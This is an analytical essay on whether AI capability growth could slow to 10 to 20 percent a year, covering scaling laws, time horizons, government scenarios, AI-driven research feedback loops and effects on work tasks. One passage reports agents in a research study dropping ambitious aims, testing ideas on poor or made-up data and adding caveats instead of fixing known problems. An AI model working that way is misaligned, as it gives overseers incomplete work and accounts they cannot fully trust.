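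The table shows the rates expected under each of the two views once the slowdown has had time to take effect. The starting point is fourfold growth in compute and 3.7-fold growth in efficiency.

| Growth in compute each year | Efficiency, if it depends on compute | Effective compute, if efficiency depends on compute | Effective compute, if efficiency keeps rising 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.7-fold | 15-fold | 15-fold |
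| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.9-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 5.6-fold |
| None | Growth slows towards zero | Growth slows towards zero | 3.7-fold |

We can't settle the dispute from past data, because compute, staff and spending on data have all grown together. The truth is probably between the two views but closer to the first. Large-scale tests clearly matter, and even if compute didn't, the number of researchers or the spending on data would have to keep growing to offset diminishing returns. Epoch AI also thinks compute is probably a strong bottleneck, though not an absolute one. If compute grows about 1.5-fold a year once spending on it can only keep pace with the economy, then even on the pessimistic view efficiency would still grow by around 50 percent a year.

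## What growth in inputs would 10 to 20 percent a year require?

If capability means how well a model predicts text, growth of 10 to 20 percent a year would require effective compute to increase 7-fold to 38-fold every year, which is roughly what developers have achieved recently. If it means the length of software tasks a model can complete, effective compute would need to grow only 24 to 50 percent a year. So capability growth of 10 to 20 percent a year could mean that the AI boom continues or that it nearly stops, depending on the measure.

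### A simple model

Let E be effective compute. Its annual growth factor is the growth factor of compute times that of efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, E grows 15-fold. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, E grows 50-fold. The model also needs a rule that links E to capability, and there are two obvious candidates.

In the first, which is log-linear like the relation Amodei described to Patel, capability rises with the logarithm of E:

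capability = a + b × ln E

Suppose a model scores 100 and each 15-fold increase in E adds 15 points. If E grows 15-fold every year, capability rises 15 percent in the first year but only 6 percent in the tenth, when the score goes from 235 to 250. To keep capability growing 15 percent a year, E would have to grow 15-fold in the first year, 23-fold in the second and nearly 14,000-fold in the tenth. Nobody could sustain that, so under this rule capability can't keep growing by a steady percentage.

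In the second, capability rises as a power of E:

capability = c × E^α

If E grows by a factor G, capability grows by a factor G^α. Steady growth in inputs now gives a steady percentage, for as long as the formula holds. For capability to grow at an annual rate g, E has to grow each year by a factor of

(1 + g)^(1/α)

The two rules are consistent because the logarithm of a power of E is linear in ln E. The ECI can therefore rise by a constant number of points while METR's time horizon grows by a constant percentage.

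### Predicting text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. If "predictive skill" means one divided by the loss, skill rises as E^0.05, so the exponent α is about 0.05. For skill to grow 10 percent a year, E must then grow 6.7-fold a year (1.1^20). For 20 percent, E must grow 38-fold a year (1.2^20).

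| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in E | Growth in predictive skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold | 22 percent |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 14 percent |
| 15 percent | 10-fold | 11.5-fold | 13 percent |
| 15 percent | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 6 percent |
| 15 percent | 14 percent | 31 percent | 1 percent |

The last row assumes that efficiency depends on compute, so efficiency growth slows when compute growth does. If compute grew only 15 percent a year, efficiency would have to rise almost sixfold a year to keep skill growing at 10 percent.

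E can grow quickly without larger training runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4 the year before, and some of these models were at the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress.

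OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. On this scale, predictive skill therefore rose 9 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another 20 percent from GPT-4 to the recent model. Most people would consider growth of 10 percent a year fast, because it would mean a step at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 every year.

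The pace was about 5 percent a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and autumn 2026. If E grew 15-fold a year, that implies an exponent of about 0.02. But the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell sharply, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artifact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern but does not rule it out.

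The exponent also depends on the loss that even a perfect model would have, which nobody knows. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022 includes such a floor, and the part of the loss above it falls with an exponent of about 0.15. With OpenAI's figures and an invented floor of 0.5, the part of the loss above the floor would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.26 since GPT-4. Skill measured by that part would have grown 14 percent a year instead of 5.

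Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a more basic objection to loss as a measure of capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. From GPT-4o to o3, predictive skill rose by 0.2 percent while the index rose by 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Loss is therefore a poor measure of total capability, though it may still be a good measure of what pre-training contributes.

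### Task length

Time horizons include the gains from reinforcement learning, and they respond much more strongly to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated that the time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power of 0.45.

A single exponent fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this is because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the large ones. Adjusting for this improved the fit, but they don't consider the evidence decisive because some of the shortfall remained and only two families were tested.

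| Exponent | What it describes | Growth if E rises 15-fold a year | Growth in E needed for 10 percent | Growth in E needed for 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | OpenAI's loss since GPT-4 | 6 percent | 117-fold | 9,100-fold |
| 0.05 | Loss in the 2020 scaling law | 14 percent | 6.7-fold | 38-fold |
| 0.15 | Loss above the floor in the 2022 scaling law | 50 percent | 1.9-fold | 3.4-fold |
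| 0.45 | METR's time horizon | 3.4-fold | 24 percent | 50 percent |

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. For capability to grow 20 percent a year, inputs must grow 9,100-fold a year in the top row and 1.5-fold a year in the bottom row.

The exponent of 0.45 fits the older record well. With E growing 15-fold a year, it implies that horizons grow 3.4-fold, and METR measured about 3.6-fold for 2019 to 2025. It fits the recent record less well, because E would have to grow about 170-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. With fivefold growth in compute, efficiency would have to rise 33-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range but more than three times its best guess.

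A temporary boost from reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation. Developers began by using very little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this compute was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would approach the total available for training in 2026 and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures don't show this slowdown yet.

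### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed. They start from two trends that were roughly constant from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, the growth of time horizons and the growth of OpenAI's compute for research and training. Because horizon growth is proportional to compute growth in their model,

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

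These are continuous growth rates. OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so the ratio in brackets was close to 1. Multiplying the exponent of 0.45 by the combined growth of compute and efficiency gives a similar figure, 0.88. As a rule of thumb, time horizons grow about as fast as compute.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. For the years after 2030, they assumed that compute would keep growing at the rate of the final projected year.

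Models then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80 percent seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The delays would be longer if the exponent falls as models get larger, which the slight flattening in the data might suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. A falling exponent could also produce a moderate rate, since it would slow the growth of time horizons even if inputs kept growing steadily.

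GPT-6 Astra reached a time horizon of about a week in autumn 2026. On the old seven-month trend, that would have happened around the start of 2028. The early arrival undermines the assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate, but it doesn't test the forecast of a slowdown, which had not been due to begin by then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 percent acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, a year before the forecast.

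Even the delayed path is much faster than 10 to 20 percent a year. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours in August 2025, and reaching a working month in 2033 would take average growth of about 70 percent a year. At 20 percent a year, it would take until around 2049.

For time horizons to grow only 10 to 20 percent a year, compute would have to grow roughly 10 to 23 percent a year. If the faster pace since 2024 reflects a lasting increase in how much added compute lengthens horizons, the figure is lower, about 6 to 12 percent. Even once spending can grow no faster than the economy, the earlier estimates put compute growth at 34 to 79 percent a year. If efficiency gains slow too, time horizons would grow about 30 to 80 percent a year, above the 10 to 20 percent range, and predictive skill would grow only 3 to 6 percent, below it.

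Growth in time horizons could later slow to 10 to 20 percent a year if chips stop improving and compute grows only as fast as the economy. But the economy would then have to grow 10 to 20 percent a year, as Amodei expects it to. If it grew at an ordinary 3 percent, horizons would also grow about 3 percent a year.

### Government scenarios for 2030

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* by Hobbs and colleagues. The paper describes four paths for AI progress and gives a rule for how task length grows on each, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes.

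| Path | Growth in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Average growth a year | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 15 percent | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days | Nearly 2-fold | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 3.3-fold | Moore's law |
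| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | Over a month | More than 3.3-fold | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Each day in the table is 24 hours of human work, so "2 days" is more than a working week and "24 days" is about three and a half working months.

Of the OECD's paths, the stall is closest to growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Task length doubles once in five years on that path, an average of 15 percent a year, although the whole increase comes in the first few months. Hobbs and colleagues also score each path on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and in the stall none of the scores changes noticeably by 2030. On the slowing path, growth would not fall below 20 percent a year until the late 2030s, if the rule continued that long. Among the seven kinds of task they examined, task length grows most slowly for driving without human intervention, but it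 still doubles every 20 months, or grows 52 percent a year.

The experts they consulted mostly expected 2030 to look like the slowing or continuing path, but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. AI progress on software tasks has since outpaced all four paths. The accelerating path gives a horizon of about 9 hours for September 2026, while GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week. If horizons grew only 10 to 20 percent a year from there, they would reach about 57 to 79 hours by mid-2030. The slowing path gives 48 hours, so even with growth that slow from now on, AI would be more capable at software than in the OECD's slowdown scenario.

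The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios built on three paths for capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Progress doesn't stall in any of them, and even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The report gives no growth rates or probabilities.

Two scenarios share the UK's slowest path, and progress slows after 2028 in both. In "Slow Burn", this happens because of limited compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier", it happens because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. By 2030, AI in both scenarios writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but people still have to step in occasionally. Growth of 10 to 20 percent a year could describe the last two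 years of either scenario. If growth at that rate began in 2026, capability in 2030 would probably be lower than in either scenario, because both allow two more years of rapid progress first.

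## Will AI that does AI research push growth above this range?

AI already speeds up AI research, and is probably the main reason that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace since late 2025. That pushes growth further above 10 to 20 percent a year. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. The speedup currently seems too small for that, but it is growing.

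### The loop and its threshold

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that it might not, because although better AI speeds up research, research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

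Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips, and 100 AI researchers take six months to double algorithmic efficiency. If the doubling applies to running models as well as training them, the same chips can now run 200 researchers. The larger team will finish the next doubling in six months if it takes twice as much work as the last, a year if it takes four times as much, and a little over four months if it takes only 1.4 times as much.

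At the threshold, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. This happens when each doubling of the total research effort to date doubles efficiency exactly once. If it doubles efficiency r times instead, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
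|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

In the bottom row, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 20 months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out, such as the time it takes to train a model, would have to slow the doubling before then.

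In the top row, efficiency triples in the first year, but annual growth falls to 20 percent after four and a half years and to 10 percent after nine and a half, so it is between 10 and 20 percent for five years. Growth is steady only if r is exactly 1, and in this example efficiency would then quadruple every year.

### A weak loop still speeds things up

People still do much of AI research, so doubling efficiency today adds far less than doubling research effort. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that research productivity has to rise 15 percent for each point that models gain on the ECI to offset the growing difficulty of the work. They estimate that it has risen about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched, which is about 0.6 of the required increase. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, since it relies on how much faster engineers say AI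 makes them, and they see ample evidence that the return per point has been increasing.

A loop below the threshold can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but it does amplify the progress that comes from more chips and more people. If the loop has strength s, each unit of progress from those sources brings about another s units, which bring another s², and so on. In the long run, the pace of progress is multiplied by

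1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

A loop strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. So a lab whose progress has doubled in speed may still be well below the threshold. Near the threshold, though, small increases in strength raise the pace by a very large amount.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the loop is now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded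 by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The central measurement is that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

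METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports, but considers that share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. By the formula above, that requires a loop strength of at least 0.44.

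The size of the jump depends on where the old trend ends and the new one begins. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of figures that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives two versions. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second estimate rests on very little. (Anyone who ignored the index's arbitrary zero could say that growth went from 10 percent a year to 19, starting from a score of about 153. On that reading, progress nearly doubled in speed without leaving the range of 10 to 20 percent.)

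Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

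METR writes in its summary that much of the hidden evidence allows several plausible interpretations and that its team still disagrees about it. The index may overstate the speed-up, because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also understate the speed-up, since some growth rates seem to have risen again very recently. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the project and isn't confident.

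Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in the finding's favour. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast.

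Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, worked through a similar case in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI speeds up nothing else, a researcher's total output in a standard economic model rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. The result barely changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the model assumes.

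Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster researchers don't create any. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of research = (gain in labour)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research only 1.8 times as fast. That happens to match the part of METR's doubling that AI would account for. A 12-fold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above anything METR measured, so either the employees overestimate their gains or something else is slowing the research.

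The eightfold figure may be inflated too. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and people now ask it for programs they would not have written by hand. When Kwa adjusts for a rough estimate of the extra length, the gain in researchers' output falls to about twofold. Research would then be about 1.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula.

### What AI can't yet do alone

Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant and makes few contributions that are fully its own. Tests of AI working alone suggest why. Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) note in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that many tests have found agents can make progress on AI research tasks when success is easy to check. But much research is more open-ended, and researchers often have to judge which ideas are promising and backtrack when one fails.

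Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work by giving AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the authors, but dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their budget for running models unspent. When their own automated reviews found the problems that the authors later raised, the agents added caveats.

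The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. Still, most of the failures were in judgment, which is also where METR found models weakest in its time-horizon research.

OpenAI's figures from November show the same division of labour inside a company. By October, agents could complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They were good at monitoring training runs but succeeded at only 35 percent of the jobs that involved launching one. In answer to separate questions, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

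The ideas, though, still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

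The slowest part of the loop limits how fast the whole can go. If finding good ideas takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else. That would still be a huge acceleration, but it would not compound. The limit disappears if AI learns to find good ideas too. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible.

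### Would full automation take off?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI can do every part of AI research. The leading companies could then run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would immediately get much faster. The paper examines whether progress would then keep accelerating without more chips.

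To answer it, Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. One estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality halves every eight months. Another is that the cost of running one halves every 3.6 months, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both, or a fourfold efficiency gain each year. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which it finds has probably grown more slowly than efficiency. If so, r is above 1 and progress accelerates.

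That choice of measure largely decides the result. OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff (fourfold a year compared with 1.6-fold). If compute matters as well as staff, as in Greenblatt's formula, then most of the growth in effort came from compute, and automated researchers can't supply more of that. For a lab with OpenAI's growth rates, the strength of the loop after full automation would be

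0.55 × ln(yearly efficiency gain) / (0.55 × ln 1.6 + 0.45 × ln 4)

| Efficiency gain each year | Strength if only staff matter | Strength if compute matters too |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 4-fold | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 4.9 | 1.4 |

In the middle column the loop is far above the threshold at every rate. In the last column it falls on either side, depending on how fast efficiency has been improving, which is itself uncertain by a factor of 25. (The calculation treats a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers. If it also makes each of them cleverer, the loop is stronger.)

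Forethought thinks there are ways around the compute problem. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments and finish training runs sooner. This is true, but better algorithms also did this in the past, so the historical record already includes the benefit and it can't be added to the ratio again. The benefit would be larger than before only if automated researchers put much more effort into reducing the compute that experiments need.

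Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion. He argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to become superhuman where a computer can check every answer, as in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. He also expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but he thinks it will still face diminishing returns and doubts that it can escape them without a major conceptual breakthrough.

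Much of his case is that full automation is still far away. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. A chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of the company's research and development tasks, but completing none of them autonomously. A system that did research by itself would have to complete many such tasks in sequence, over weeks or months, without anyone to correct it.

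Naam and Forethought disagree about how much an improvement in AI contributes to further research. Forethought assumes that AI can do the whole job, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and that more researchers will keep finding improvements about as readily as people have. Naam starts from systems that still need people to direct them, and expects diminishing returns to outweigh the gains from better AI even once the systems can direct themselves.

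Naam's estimate looks too low for the present. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. METR's estimate implies about 80 percent. Even the bottom of its range for the overall speed-up, 30 percent, is slightly above Naam's range if AI caused all of it. He could still be right if the gains METR measured are confined to easily checked tasks and don't make models much better at research. Cunningham and colleagues take that possibility seriously, and distinguish narrow capabilities, which may improve quickly on tests of AI research, from the broader ones that most economically valuable work needs.

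Forethought's case is harder to test, since it applies only once AI can do everything. One weakness is that it is unclear how much research slows when compute for experiments runs short, though data from today's labs could help to resolve this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, data, experiments and running models. Outsiders cannot settle the question without figures like these.

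### Could growth still be 10 to 20 percent?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, holds the view furthest from a moderate rate. The scenario projected runaway progress fairly soon, as do recent updates from the project's leaders, according to Naam.

The evidence on the scenario is mixed. Naam points out in his September essay that the scenario had the best models succeeding at 80 percent of 11-hour tasks by July 2026, whereas OpenAI's agents reached that success rate only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. But Mowshowitz thinks the doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. If the project is right, growth will exceed 10 to 20 percent a year for the next few years on any measure that still has room to rise.

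The other positions allow a steady rate, though usually a faster one. If spending keeps pace with an economy that grows 10 percent a year and chips improve by 30 percent a year, the earlier calculation has compute eventually growing 43 percent a year. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates then imply that time horizons would grow 37 percent a year without feedback from AI. Feedback raises that figure and reduces how fast compute can grow while time horizons stay within the range.

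| Strength of the loop | Who puts it there | Yearly growth in time horizon if compute grows 43 percent | Yearly growth in compute needed for 10 to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37 percent | 11 to 23 percent |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Naam | 42 to 48 percent | 9 to 21 percent |
| 0.44 | Implied by METR's estimate | 76 percent | 6 to 12 percent |
| 0.6 | Cunningham and colleagues | 119 percent | 4 to 9 percent |
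| Above 1 | Forethought, after full automation | Keeps rising | No rate would do |

Even on Naam's view, time horizons would grow more than twice as fast as the top of the range. The evidence from METR and OpenAI points to one of the middle rows for as long as people have to supply the ideas. In every row except the last, growth could slow to 10 to 20 percent a year if compute nearly stopped growing. If compute stopped growing entirely, the growth rate would keep falling.

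The table also holds the strength of the loop fixed, but it will probably rise as AI takes over more of the research. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace of progress again, even if compute kept growing at the same rate. For capability to grow at any steady rate, either the share of research that AI can usefully do would have to stop rising, or growth in compute would have to slow by just enough to offset the rise.

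## What would steady growth do to tasks and jobs?

The share of text-based work tasks that AI completes acceptably grew about 13 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. It can't keep growing at that rate for long, because it can't pass 100 percent. Total employment has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, though companies in some countries are hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. But as the share of tasks AI can complete nears 100 percent, further gains could affect jobs more than earlier ones did, because a long piece of work usually succeeds only if nearly every step does.

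### AI on ordinary work tasks

The 13 percent comes from data collected by MIT's FutureTech research group. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI progress reaches the workplace. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, while in a "rising tide" it improves gradually at most tasks at once.

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and selected 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each up to about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks.

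Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 meant the answer had to be redone from scratch, 7 meant it was just good enough to use without edits, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a success, and about 60 percent of the 60,845 scores were that high.

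The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2 hours 45 minutes. The success rate was only six or seven percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. In the data behind METR's time horizons, success falls about four times as steeply. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the difference may be that METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while theirs cover a much wider range of work. Success rates also varied fairly little by occupation, from 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

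On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The models improved at a similar pace on shorter and longer tasks.

The first version of the study, from April 2026, used about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* reports that the April version projected success rates of 80 to 95 percent by 2029. The July version used about twice as many tasks and more than three times as many ratings, and it projects 88 to 97 percent by 2030. Extending the April forecast by one year at the measured pace would give 85 to 96 percent, so the July forecast is only slightly more optimistic.

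The models achieved these success rates under favourable conditions. They had all the information they needed and never had to find a file, use other software or ask a colleague. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the rates don't mean the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today". However, the newest models in the study are from August 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

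### Why 13 percent a year can't last

Five quarters are one and a quarter years, so a rise from 60 to 70 percent gives a yearly growth factor of

(70 / 60)^(4/5) ≈ 1.13

Of the measures of what AI can do at work, this one is the closest match to growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. In the same data, though, the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold a year. Both figures describe the same improvement. Because success hardly depends on task length, a small rise in the success rate at every length increased the length of task that models complete 60 percent of the time from an hour and a half to around 70 hours. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

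If the success rate kept growing 13 percent a year from 70 percent, it would reach 100 percent in mid-2028. The paper's model instead assumes that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by a constant factor. The odds rose from 1.5 to 2.3 in five quarters, or about 42 percent a year. If they keep growing at that rate, the success rate will follow this path.

| Third quarter | Success rate | Growth in success rate over the year | Fall in failure rate over the year |
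|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70 percent | | |
| 2026 | 77 percent | 10 percent | 23 percent |
| 2027 | 83 percent | 7 percent | 25 percent |
| 2028 | 87 percent | 5 percent | 26 percent |
| 2029 | 91 percent | 4 percent | 27 percent |
| 2030 | 93 percent | 3 percent | 28 percent |

Annual growth in the success rate falls below 10 percent almost immediately and keeps shrinking, even though AI progress continues at the same pace. The failure rate better reflects what a user would notice. Between 2029 and 2030, AI gets only 3 percent more tasks right, but people have 28 percent fewer mistakes to correct.

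Higher standards take longer to reach. Mertens and colleagues project that 78 to 91 percent of AI answers will be better than an average worker's by 2030, and that AI could reach nearly perfect success at average quality by 2035. They treat all these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Jobs made of linked steps

Much work consists of steps that depend on each other. A bookkeeper who enters an invoice wrongly will also get the monthly total wrong, and then the tax return. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the result, then

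chance that the whole job succeeds = p^n

If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 88 percent raises success on the whole job from 11 to 28 percent. Each step succeeds 1.1 times as often, so the whole job succeeds 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as often. Another 10 percent gain per step, to 96.8 percent, raises success on the whole job to 72 percent.

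| Success on each step | Success on a ten-step job | Number of steps AI can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 11 percent | 3 |
| 88 percent | 28 percent | 5 |
| 96.8 percent | 72 percent | 21 |

Two years of 10 percent growth in the success rate on each step would turn a system that nearly always fails at this job into one that usually succeeds. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look sudden to someone whose job consists of many of them. Growth couldn't continue at 10 percent for a third year, because that rate would already be 96.8 percent and could rise only another 3.3 percent before reaching 100.

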